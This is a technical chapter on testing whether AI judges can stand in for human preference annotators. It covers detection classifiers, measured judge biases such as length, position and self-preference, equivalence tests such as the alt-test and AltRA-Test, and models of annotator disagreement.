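A classifier test trains a program to guess which source a label came from, then measures its accuracy on labels held out of training. If the two sources supplied equal numbers of labels for the same pairs and the accuracy is reliably above 50 percent, the sources differ. The pairs need to be the same because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognize the prompts.

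This works with one label per pair because the classifier looks for patterns across pairs. The method assumes that differences between the sources depend on features of the responses, such as length. An AI judge that always picks the response shown first is easy for a classifier to identify if the dataset includes the order. But if the developer shuffles the order and discards the record of it, the judge's labels look random, and no test can distinguish them from real ones.

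When two sources differ only slightly in their habits, a classifier can barely tell them apart from a single label. In the earlier example, people chose the longer response 55 percent of the time and an AI judge did so 62 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only length would predict "judge" when the source chose the longer response and "people" when it didn't, and would be right 53.5 percent of the time. If the classifier is given 16 labels from the same source, it can count the longer choices and reach about 61 percent accuracy. With 100 labels it reaches 76 percent, although the difference between the sources is still seven points.

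Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, built a classifier called J-Detector to identify AI judgments that people pass off as their own, for example in peer review. J-Detector uses the judgment itself and simple measurements of the text, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability, sentence complexity and the frequency of hedging words such as "may". It also uses scores from a small language model, Qwen3-8B, for qualities such as style, wording and format. For a pair of responses, it also uses the differences between their measurements. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, turns these features into a score for how likely the judgment is to have come from an AI model. For a group of judgments from one source, J-Detector adds up the scores.

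Li and colleagues tested it on four public datasets of human judgments, adding judgments from 20 AI models. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of AI judgments that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On these data, guessing gives an F1 of about 50 percent. The table shows results for groups of four judgments. Longformer is an older text classifier that takes only the judgments as input. The last column shows results for Qwen3-8B used alone as a detector.

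| Dataset | What each judgment contains | J-Detector (random forest) | Longformer | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2 | Five scores for a chatbot response | 99.5 | 98.1 | 51.5 |
| NeurIPS reviews | Five scores for a research paper | 97.0 | 96.2 | 43.9 |
| ANTIQUE | A relevance ranking of answers to a question | 82.6 | 30.6 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | A preference between two responses, from −3 to 3 | 74.0 | 54.5 | 50.3 |

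HelpSteer3's labels are the closest to ordinary preference labels, and its AI judgments were the hardest for J-Detector to detect. F1 was 63.9 percent for a single judgment and 85.0 percent for groups of sixteen. As in the length example, F1 rose because larger groups provide more evidence of the same difference.

Much of that difference may have been in how strongly the sources expressed their preferences. When Li and colleagues reduced the HelpSteer3 scale from seven values to three, so that "much better" and "slightly better" counted as the same answer, F1 fell from 72.9 to 57.7 percent. A developer who trains only on which response won would discard the same information, so a detector could tell the sources apart using a difference that has no effect on the trained model.

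If a classifier beats chance at telling the two sources apart on the same pairs, the sources differ, but its accuracy doesn't measure how much the difference matters. With enough labels, a classifier can detect a gap of half a percentage point that would have no noticeable effect on training. Failure to detect a difference is weak evidence that the sources are the same, and showing sameness calls for an equivalence test. On HelpSteer3, a tester using only Qwen3-8B would have concluded that the AI labels looked human, but J-Detector found a clear difference in the same data.

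Detection also depends on which AI judges the developer uses. Li and colleagues found that judgments from larger models, and from models that people rate highly as chatbots, were harder to distinguish from human ones. Detection was also harder when the AI judgments came from a mixture of models, with F1 on HelpSteer2 falling from 99.8 to 66.9 percent. A mixture may resemble a pool of human judges more closely, or it may just give the classifier a less consistent pattern to learn.

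### Length and style

J-Detector's features come from earlier research on the biases of AI judges. A developer who wants to replace people with an AI judge needs to know whether the people share those biases. Findeis and colleagues measured how strongly different traits were associated with winning in the MultiPref data, on a scale from −1 to 1. The value for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4-Turbo's labels. All five sets tended to favor the wordier answer, and the non-experts were closer to the AI model than to the experts.

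These figures don't show that anyone liked length for its own sake, since longer answers may also have been better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model, judged which answers were more verbose, and AI ratings of verbosity depend heavily on raw length. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation with length was 0.87 for AI ratings and 0.44 for human ratings.

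Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by changing one feature at a time. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five AI judges 50 pairs in which one answer was the other padded to almost three times its length. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a syntax for headings, bullet points and bold text. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer minus the share in which it chose the other, so a judge with no preference would score zero.

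| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The AI judges disagreed about length, and some did not favor longer answers. Their preference for markdown was more consistent. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o and 73 to 97 percent for the other four judges. This is a small sample for comparing the judges with people, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

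A larger experiment suggests that people like some kinds of formatting more than others. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The AI systems they tested, which included reward models and AI judges, chose answers with more list-like structure 89.5 percent of the time. But the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15 percent of those pairs, so people must have liked the lists too, and the strong preference was mostly not a difference between the sources.

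On flattery, however, AI judges chose the answer that agreed excessively with the user about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did. Across all five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the AI systems disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Some of that disagreement is probably noise from close pairs.

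### Position

A judge with a position bias favors a response because of where it appears. The usual check is to show the judge the same pair in both orders and count how often its verdict changes. Random inconsistency alone can't raise the expected reversal rate above 50 percent, because a judge that chooses a given response with probability p regardless of order reverses its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

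Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found reversals in 55.4 percent of cases among judges from four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). The figure for Gemma was 78.8 percent. These judges must often have judged by order instead of content.

All four families date from 2024, and newer judges are much less affected by answer order. Soumik gave five models two identical answers to judge and found position scores of 0.04 or less for all of them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

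The same study found position bias in all eight typed decision models it tested. These models return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, and they cost far less to run. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone also lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

Lukassen and colleagues separate bias from inconsistency by sending each original prompt twice. They take the share of verdicts that change when they alter the prompt, subtract the share that change when they repeat it, and test the difference for significance by shuffling answers within each item. They call the difference a bias only if its 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above five percentage points, which excludes differences that are detectable but tiny. A judge that misses this threshold isn't necessarily unbiased, because too little data can also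 produce that result.

Randomizing the order stops position bias from favoring one system over another, but the affected labels still become noise.

### Self-preference

AI judges can also favor text from models related to themselves. This is hard to measure because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better. Awuni and colleagues had each of four model families judge answers from all four, in 9,312 comparisons. No judge saw its own answers, and the answers from its family came from a model of a different size. A simple calculation compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, but the resulting scores mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Qwen, which wrote the best answers by the judges' combined verdicts, looked strongly biased at 16 percentage points, while Yi, which wrote the worst, looked unbiased at −0.4.

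The researchers then compared different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the others. Yi's answers received 49.7 percent from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the others. Both judges therefore supported their own family about 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The gap was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and it averaged 6.7 over the four families. Accounting for human verdicts on the same answers barely changed the gap.

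Familiarity may explain much of the same-family effect. Each judge predicted its own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61 percent. Two AI judges with similar overall accuracy may therefore not be interchangeable when one is related to a model whose responses they are labeling.

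## Equivalence and non-inferiority tests for replacing a human annotator

To show that an AI judge can replace people, a tester needs an equivalence test, a method that comes from drug regulation. Since 2025, researchers have developed three such procedures for deciding whether an AI model can replace a human annotator.

### Two one-sided tests

The maker of a generic drug has to show that patients absorb about as much of it as of the original. In the United States, makers once did this by finding no significant difference in a trial that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percent. A drug could fail under that rule if its trial was precise, because precise data make even a trivial difference significant. In 1987 Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that two one-sided tests work better, and they became the standard method.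 Under the usual rule, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of average absorption has to lie between 80 and 125 percent.

The procedure tests each end of the margin separately. If d is the observed difference, m is the margin and SE is the standard error (the typical sampling error in d), the two test statistics are:

z₁ = (d + m) / SE and z₂ = (d − m) / SE

If z₁ is above 1.645, we reject the hypothesis that the new source is lower by m or more at the 5 percent level. If z₂ is below −1.645, we reject the hypothesis that it is higher by m or more at the same level. Equivalence requires both rejections, while non-inferiority requires only the first.

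Suppose a panel of experts has judged a large collection of pairs, and crowd workers match the panel on 65 percent of a random sample. A developer will accept an AI judge whose match rate on another random sample is within five percentage points of the workers'. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| Judge's match rate | Pairs per source | p, lower by five points or more | p, higher by five points or more | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
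| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63% | 1,500 | 0.04 | < 0.001 | Yes | Yes |
| 63% | 1,000 | 0.08 | < 0.001 | No | No |
| 73% | 1,500 | < 0.001 | 0.96 | Yes | No |

In the top row, the standard error is 1.75 points, so z₁ is (−2 + 5) / 1.75 = 1.71 and z₂ is (−2 − 5) / 1.75 = −4.0. A conventional test would find no significant difference between 63 and 65 percent at either sample size, but only the larger sample supports equivalence. A judge that matches the experts on 73 percent of pairs is clearly not worse than the workers, but it is not equivalent to them.

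### Average and individual equivalence

The usual drug rule compares averages, which can hide large differences between patients. If half the patients absorb 25 percent more of the generic than the original and the other half absorb 20 percent less, the two drugs have the same average on the ratio scale that regulators use, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A new patient could start on either drug with the same expected result, but a patient who switched would absorb a noticeably different dose.

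Individual equivalence is a stricter standard that rules this out. It compares how much a patient's absorption changes after a switch with how much it varies when the patient takes the original twice. The FDA considered requiring it around 2000 but kept average equivalence as its normal standard.

For preference labels, average equivalence could mean that two sources choose the longer response equally often. Individual equivalence would mean that they have the same label probability on every pair. Few datasets have enough labels per pair to check that directly, but a test from radiology comes closer than a comparison of averages. The biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski proposed it in 2001 to decide whether doctors could read digital images instead of film. The test compares how often two readers agree when both use film with how often they agree when one uses film and the other a screen. If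 agreement falls by less than a margin, the two kinds of image are interchangeable.

A developer can compare how often two people agree with how often a person and an AI judge agree in the same way. In the earlier example with coding and medical pairs, the human pool and the AI judge each matched the panel 75 percent of the time. Two people from the pool would agree on 67 percent of those pairs on average, but a person and the judge would agree on only 58 percent. This comparison shows a difference between the pool and the judge that does not appear in their agreement with the panel.

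All three procedures for AI annotators use a version of this idea, replacing a human annotator with the AI judge and measuring whether agreement falls.

### The alt-test

The alt-test, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares an LLM judge with one human annotator at a time. It requires at least three annotators, and the paper recommends 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, compute the share of the remaining annotators whose label matches the judge's, and the share whose label matches the omitted person's.
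2. Compute two advantage probabilities. The judge's is the share of items on which it matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the person's is the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. A tie counts for both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the judge's advantage probability is lower than the person's by the margin ε or more, using a paired t-test across items. If the test rejects it, the judge wins against that person.
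4. Repeat for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
5. Divide the number of wins by the number of annotators. The judge passes if this winning rate is at least 0.5.

Because ties count for both sides, the difference between the two advantage probabilities is the share of items on which the person did strictly better minus the share on which the judge did. Suppose that, of 100 items, the judge matches the other annotators better on 15, the person does so on 20, and they tie on 65. The advantage probabilities are then 0.80 for the judge and 0.85 for the person. With a margin of 0.1, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.20, so the judge doesn't win. With a margin of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.006, so the judge wins even though the person did better on more items.

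The correction limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wins that are mistakes. The alt-test uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which stays valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because each annotator also serves as a reference for the others. With three annotators and a target rate of 5 percent, the method compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then counts that test and every test with a smaller p-value as a win. If the p-values are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.20, the judge wins against two of the three annotators and passes with a winning rate of 0.67.

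*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but results on preference labels were poor. On MT-Bench, where three experts chose the better of two conversations or declared a tie, none of the six models won against any expert with simple prompts, even with a margin of 0.2. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 percent of items, which seems respectable given that two experts agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. But most items had only two expert labels, so "the remaining annotators" usually meant one person, and the majority label was often one that only two people shared.

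Ties also let a judge pass without telling good items from bad. In SummEval, a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, 89 percent of summaries received the top score for factual consistency from a majority of annotators. A judge that always gave the top score would tie on nearly every item and pass. Mistral-7B passed on this part of the dataset because it gave top scores about as often as people did, though its scores across all of SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* acknowledges the flaw and proposes giving more weight to items with rare labels. In preference data, a judge could pass the same way by always choosing the response from the stronger model. Shuffling the order of the responses wouldn't help, because the test compares verdicts pair by pair.

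### The statistical Turing test

He et al. ask whether an AI model can join a group of annotators without changing how well the group agrees. They call this a statistical Turing test, after Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation.

The test first computes Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, for a group of human annotators. It then replaces each person's labels in turn with the model's and recomputes alpha each time. He and colleagues use a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the same data, to see how much these values depend on the choice of items. They then apply two one-sided tests to the difference between the average alpha with the model and the average alpha without it.

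The margin comes from a second group of people who labeled the same items. The tester subtracts the second group's alpha from the first's and multiplies the difference by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The margin is meant to allow about as much difference as already exists between two groups of people.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on movie ratings from MovieLens, with two groups of 19 people, and on the truthfulness of political statements from PolitiFact, with two groups of 43. Each test used 100 items. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column gives the larger of the two one-sided p-values for GPT-4o mini.

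| Dataset | Average margin | Alpha, people only | Alpha with GPT-4o mini | Alpha with random labels | p for GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 |
| PolitiFact | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 |

GPT-4o mini therefore passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues conclude that AI models are better substitutes for people on matters of preference than on tasks that require knowledge. They add that the model's training data probably included a lot about these movies, which wouldn't help a model judge new chatbot responses.

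The p-values have a serious problem, because a tester could make any observed difference inside the margin look statistically certain by running more bootstrap iterations. The standard error in the test is s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where s is the standard deviation of the bootstrapped alphas and n₁ and n₂ should reflect how much data the tester has. He and colleagues describe these sample sizes as B₁ and B₂, where B is their symbol for the number of bootstrap iterations. With 300 iterations, the standard error is about 8 percent of s. Running 30,000 would reduce it to 0.8 percent of s without any new movie ratings.

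The results on MovieLens fit this explanation. He and colleagues varied B from 50 to 500 and found that the p-values tended to fall as B grew, which they interpret as increasing stability. In a sound bootstrap, more iterations make the p-value less variable but don't systematically lower it. The standard deviation of the bootstrapped differences already measures the uncertainty, so it should not be divided by the square root of B. The p-value of 0.004 therefore probably overstates the evidence. GPT-4o mini may still be equivalent to a typical rater on MovieLens, since alpha was the same with and without it, but showing that would require a valid test.

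The PolitiFact result is just as hard to interpret. Alpha changed by only 0.002 when GPT-4o mini replaced a person, well inside the average margin of 0.034. But the margin had a standard deviation of 0.030 across the ten runs, so it must have been close to zero in some of them, and the reported p-value is an average over all ten. He et al. partly attribute the failure to small margins and high variability. They also point out that GPT-4o mini tended to avoid the extreme labels, unlike the human raters.

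Random labels lowered alpha on PolitiFact by 0.008, about a quarter of the average margin. They failed the test too, but would have passed at that margin with enough data. One person in a group of 43 has little effect on the group's agreement, and He and colleagues derive that the effect of a substitution shrinks in proportion to the size of the group. If the margin doesn't shrink as well, the test will eventually accept any substitute as the group grows.

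### AltRA-Test

Both earlier tests require a record of who gave each label, and the same people must label many of the same items. Preference datasets often divide the labeling among many people or omit their identities. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for these cases. It requires only three human labels per item, and anyone can provide them. Of their 20 datasets, 11 didn't meet the requirements of the older tests.

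Omar and colleagues draw a bootstrap sample of items and pick three human labels for each. They then copy this panel, replacing one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the judge's label. They compute alpha for both panels, subtract the all-human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's, and add the margin. They repeat this 300 times, and the judge passes if at least 95 percent of the results are above zero. More repetitions would only make that percentage more precise, so the test avoids the problem with He and colleagues' p-values.

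The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

The mixed panel's alpha can fall by at most 0.012 if alpha among people is 0.88, and by at most 0.072 if it is 0.28. For panels of more than three, the margin shrinks in proportion to the panel size, because replacing one annotator has less effect.

Omar and colleagues first tried AltRA-Test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels and could make the judge more or less accurate than the human annotators. With four possible labels, judges that were more accurate than the annotators passed 88 percent of the time with 100 items and 98 percent with 200. Less accurate judges passed about 1 percent of the time in both cases. At the same false acceptance rate, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good judges than the alt-test or a one-sided version of the statistical Turing test did.

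Results were weaker with only two possible labels, as in a simple preference between two responses. The better judges passed 82 percent of the time with 200 items, and less often with 100. The generally recommended 100 or so items are therefore too few for preference labels without ties or degrees of preference.

On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which asked the judge to reason before answering, 71 combinations passed (35 percent). When each judge could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, 95 passed (47 percent). Part of that increase probably comes from having several chances to pass on the same items. With the best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, 83 passed.

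The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. Every judge passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews, but none passed for the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. On MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot preferences, alpha among the human annotators was 0.28. The table gives alpha for the mixed panels with the default prompt.

| Judge | Alpha, mixed panel |
| --- | --- |
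| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.12 |

The margin on MultiPref sets the lowest acceptable alpha at about 0.21, which excludes the bottom four models. A model that scores above 0.21 can still fail, because the test must also rule out a true value below 0.21. Replacing a person with Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.7 Flash raised agreement.

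One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a check against correct answers because it contains human labels for small photographs whose true categories are known. The average person labeled 94 percent of the tested photographs correctly. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

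This is good evidence that the test works when people mostly agree and there is a right answer. It is weaker evidence that the test works for preferences, where people disagree much more and there may be no right answer. The 45 combinations also came from only ten models, so they are not 45 independent checks.

The choice of test can change the result. Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test and the alt-test on 94 combinations of judge and dataset, and the tests gave the same result in 68. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test but none passed the alt-test. We cannot tell which test was right without correct labels.

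### Who sets the margin

The developer who wants to save money on labels usually also chooses the margin, and a larger margin makes the test easier to pass. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* varied the alt-test's margin for four models. The models passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every one when it was below 0.05. Between those values, the outcome depended heavily on the margin.

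The alt-test's rule of thumb is a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This gives an AI judge the most leeway when it replaces the most qualified people, which is the opposite of what a developer who worries about mistakes would want. In the example with 100 items, the judge did slightly worse than the person, but it would win if that person were an expert and lose if they were a crowd worker. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* defends the rule on the grounds that replacing experts saves more money and that experts' labels are more reliable. It accepts any margin that researchers can justify, and lists the consequences of mistakes among the things to consider.

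The statistical Turing test bases its margin only partly on human data. He and colleagues don't recommend a value for the fraction, and the difference between two human groups can be close to zero by chance. It can even be negative, because the formula subtracts one alpha from the other without taking the absolute value.

For AltRA-Test, Omar and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 by simulation. At that value, nearly all the better judges passed and very few of the worse ones did. At about 0.135, the worse ones would have passed 5 percent of the time. Fixing the factor in advance makes it harder to pick a convenient margin after seeing the results.

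The factor also allows the judge to disagree with people more than Omar and colleagues' description suggests, because their limit of a 10 percent increase in disagreement is an average over the whole panel. In a panel of three, one of the three pairs of labelers is still two humans. So if the judge uses each label about as often as people do, it can disagree with people 15 percent more often than they disagree with one another. With two possible labels and an alpha of 0.28, two people disagree on 36 percent of items, and the judge could disagree with a person on up to 41 percent.

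None of these margins is based on an estimate of how label differences affect a trained model. That effect depends partly on whether the disagreements are random or concentrated on one kind of response.

### Judges that agree too much

A judge can pass the alt-test or AltRA-Test by being more consistent than a person. In the earlier example, where people choose the favorite response with probability 0.7 on every pair and the judge always chooses it, alpha among people is 0.16. Replacing one of three people with the judge doubles alpha to 0.32. The judge would easily pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test, because the increase of 0.16 is larger than AltRA-Test's margin of 0.084. A different judge that chose the favorite response with probability 0.7, as people do, would leave alpha unchanged and could pass both tests.

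The alt-test also favors the more consistent judge. In this example, the judge would match the other two people better than the omitted person does on about 15 percent of pairs, and worse on about 3 percent. With 100 pairs, the judge would usually pass even with a margin of zero. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* proves that for labels like these, the best possible judge always gives the majority's answer.

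Omar and colleagues argue that non-inferiority tests suit most replacement decisions, because developers usually want one good label per item and a judge that captures the shared opinion more reliably than a single person is an improvement. The judge raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. But a reward model trained on such a judge's labels would learn larger score gaps.

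Omar and colleagues offer an equivalence version of the test for cases where the variation between people matters. It also rejects judges that raise agreement by more than the margin. At the default factor of 0.1, the share of better judges that passed fell from 98 to 3 percent. This version also needs far more data. Even with a slightly wider margin, simulated judges exactly as accurate as people passed only 7 percent of the time with 100 items and 52 percent with 300.

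An equivalence test on agreement can still accept a judge with very different preferences. In the coding and medical example, people chose the panel's favorite with probability 0.9 on coding pairs and 0.6 on medical pairs, and two people agreed 67 percent of the time on average. Suppose a judge chooses the favorite with probability 1 on coding pairs but only 0.2 on medical pairs. A person and this judge would agree on 90 percent of coding pairs and 44 percent of medical pairs, which also averages 67 percent. The judge's higher agreement on coding pairs exactly offsets its lower agreement on medical pairs, where it usually rejects the panel's favorite.

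### When people barely agree

A judge can also pass because the human annotators' labels are noisy. According to the alt-test's guidance, high disagreement usually makes the test harder to pass. With a fixed margin, however, the opposite can happen. Suppose three people and a judge all choose between two responses by flipping coins. On half of the pairs, the two remaining people disagree, so the judge and the omitted person tie. On half of the other pairs, the judge and the omitted person tie because they chose the same response. With 100 pairs and a margin of 0.2, the t statistic would be about −4 on average, and the judge would nearly always win.

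This happens with real data too. Alpha was only 0.05 among people who rated synthetic speech in the SOMOS dataset. Omar and colleagues tested seven audio models on it with their best prompts. Six passed the alt-test with a margin of 0.1, and all seven passed AltRA-Test.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends reporting how well the human annotators agree with each other and, when agreement is low, using a margin below 0.1 and more items. It also asks researchers to publish the human labels, since a developer could make a judge look good by comparing it with careless annotators.

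AltRA-Test's margin grows with disagreement, so it has the same weakness in a different form. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that gave random labels, with these results:

| Alpha among people | Random judge passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Never |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 6–12% of runs |
| Below 0.05 | 62–92% of runs |

They therefore recommend the test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2. This limit is sensible because more data would make the problem worse. By the test's formulas, a random judge that uses each label as often as people do lowers a three-person panel's alpha by two thirds. That loss is within the margin whenever alpha among people is below about 0.13. With enough items, a random judge would therefore pass on the datasets of image and web page preferences, where alpha is 0.12. MultiPref's alpha is above the recommended limit.

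Omar and colleagues say that when agreement is near zero, replacing a person with a judge that passes the test won't change much. That holds for a single label but not for a large dataset. In the earlier video example, alpha was only 0.04, but a majority of 80 people would nearly always pick the favorite. A random judge could pass the test as a replacement for any one of them, but 80 labels from that judge would contain no information about the favorite.

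### Errors that people and AI share

All three tests use human labels as the standard, so they can't detect a mistake that people and the judge both make. Suppose three people label 100 pairs, and on 20 of them they all prefer a longer response that contains an error. If a judge makes the same 20 mistakes and agrees with them on every other pair, no agreement test would give a reason to reject it. A judge that gets those 20 pairs right and agrees with people on the rest would lose to each person on 20 pairs and tie on 80, so its greater accuracy would make it fail the alt-test with a margin of 0.1.

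Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and measured its effect in a simulation. Each item had one tempting wrong answer, which accounted for at least half of the errors by anyone biased toward it. When both the people and the judge had this bias, judges that were less accurate than people passed AltRA-Test 2 percent of the time, and every more accurate judge passed. When only the people had it, less accurate judges still passed 2 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the alt-test, but the AltRA-Test pass rate for more accurate judges fell to 91 percent.

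The simulation suggests that AltRA-Test can tolerate some shared error. But the simulation doesn't cover cases like the 20 long responses, where every person makes the same mistake on the same pair. This could easily happen with preference labels, because human annotators and AI judges are both known to favor longer answers. Omar and colleagues reply that many tasks have no correct answer apart from human judgment. That is a fair point about tone or style, but a response with a factual error is wrong even if everyone prefers it. To find such mistakes, a developer needs pairs with independently checked answers, as in the CIFAR-10H comparison.

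## Models of annotator disagreement and tests within groups

The replacement tests compare an AI judge with a pool of people as a whole, so a judge can pass and still differ systematically from some of those people. A model of disagreement describes each source by a few parameters, such as its error rates or its preference for long answers. If the model is right, two sources with equal parameters are the same. A model also makes it possible to compare two sources when each pair has only one label, which no test can do without assumptions. The model assumes that many pairs share the same parameters.

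### Error rates for each source

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene wanted to know how often doctors made mistakes when they rated patients' fitness for anesthesia. Nobody knew the correct ratings. Their model gives each item an unobserved true label and each labeler a confusion matrix, which holds the chance of each possible answer for each true label. In the earlier example of two judges with the same kappa but different kinds of error, the matrices differ sharply if the people's labels count as true:

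| Judge | Picks the longer response when it is better | Picks the shorter response when it is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Length bias | 1.00 | 0.375 |

When the true labels are unknown, Dawid and Skene's method estimates them together with the matrices:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each labeler's matrix by comparing their labels with the guesses.
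3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label, which gives accurate labelers more weight.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one labeler is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time. If the two weaker labelers choose the first response and the stronger one chooses the second, the second response is better with probability 0.8.

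The method needs at least three labelers. With two labelers and two possible labels, the data provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns. A third labeler raises both numbers to seven. The tester must also assume that labelers are right more often than wrong, because swapping the true labels and reversing every matrix fits the data equally well.

To test whether two sources have the same error rates, the tester fits the model twice, once with one error matrix for both sources and once with a separate matrix for each. Separate matrices always fit at least as well. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the amount by which they increase the log probability of the observed labels. With two possible labels, separate matrices add two parameters, and a statistic above 5.99 is significant at the 5 percent level in large samples.

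The model assumes that every pair has one right answer and that labelers make mistakes independently. If people and an AI judge all favor a longer response that contains an error, the model will count their shared mistake as the right answer. If a minority of labelers has different taste, the model will estimate a high error rate for them.

### Scores that depend on the source

The Bradley-Terry model can describe differences in taste without treating anyone as wrong. In its usual form, the log-odds of a label, log[g / (1 − g)], equal the difference between the two responses' scores. A source effect adds a term for who gave the label:

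log[g / (1 − g)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b × d

Here d describes the pair (for example, 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer), and b is the weight this source gives to length beyond what the shared scores include. Because only score differences matter, estimating the model requires a restriction, as *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) explains. The tester can set one score in each pair to zero, and b to zero for the human pool. The judge's b then measures how much more the judge favors length than people do.

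The test for equal parameters works as before, but it can detect only differences that the model includes. In the earlier example, people chose the panel's favorite with probability 0.9 on coding pairs and 0.6 on medical pairs, and the AI judge did the reverse. Suppose each source labels 100 pairs on each topic and the observed rates match these probabilities. A model with one overall accuracy parameter per source gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of zero, because both sources average 0.75. If each source instead has a separate parameter for each topic, the statistic is about 51, far above the threshold of 5.99. To show equivalence, the tester still needs a confidence interval for the source effect that lies inside a margin.

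Labelers within a source also differ from one another, and a hierarchical model gives each of them a parameter drawn from a distribution for the group. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model to combine each clinician's judgments across mental healthcare questions. The fewer labels someone has given, the more the model moves their estimate toward the group average. Suppose the average labeler chooses the longer response 55 percent of the time, and about two thirds of labelers are between 43 and 67 percent. A labeler who chose the longer response in 8 of 10 pairs would get an estimate of about 64 percent, while one who chose it in 800 of 1,000 would get an estimate close to 80 percent.

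This variation between people can change the result of a test. In the earlier example, people chose the longer response 55 percent of the time and the AI judge 62 percent, with 2,000 labels from each. If every label is independent, the difference in log-odds is about 4.5 standard errors. If five people supplied all the human labels and vary as much as in the last example, the same difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, and more labels from those five people would barely increase it.

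### Finding the pairs that sources treat differently

Psychometrics, the study of tests and questionnaires, has a long-established method for comparing groups item by item. An exam question shows differential item functioning if people from two groups who have the same overall ability have different chances of answering it correctly. For preference labels, a pair takes the place of the question, and a labeler's choices on other pairs that of ability.

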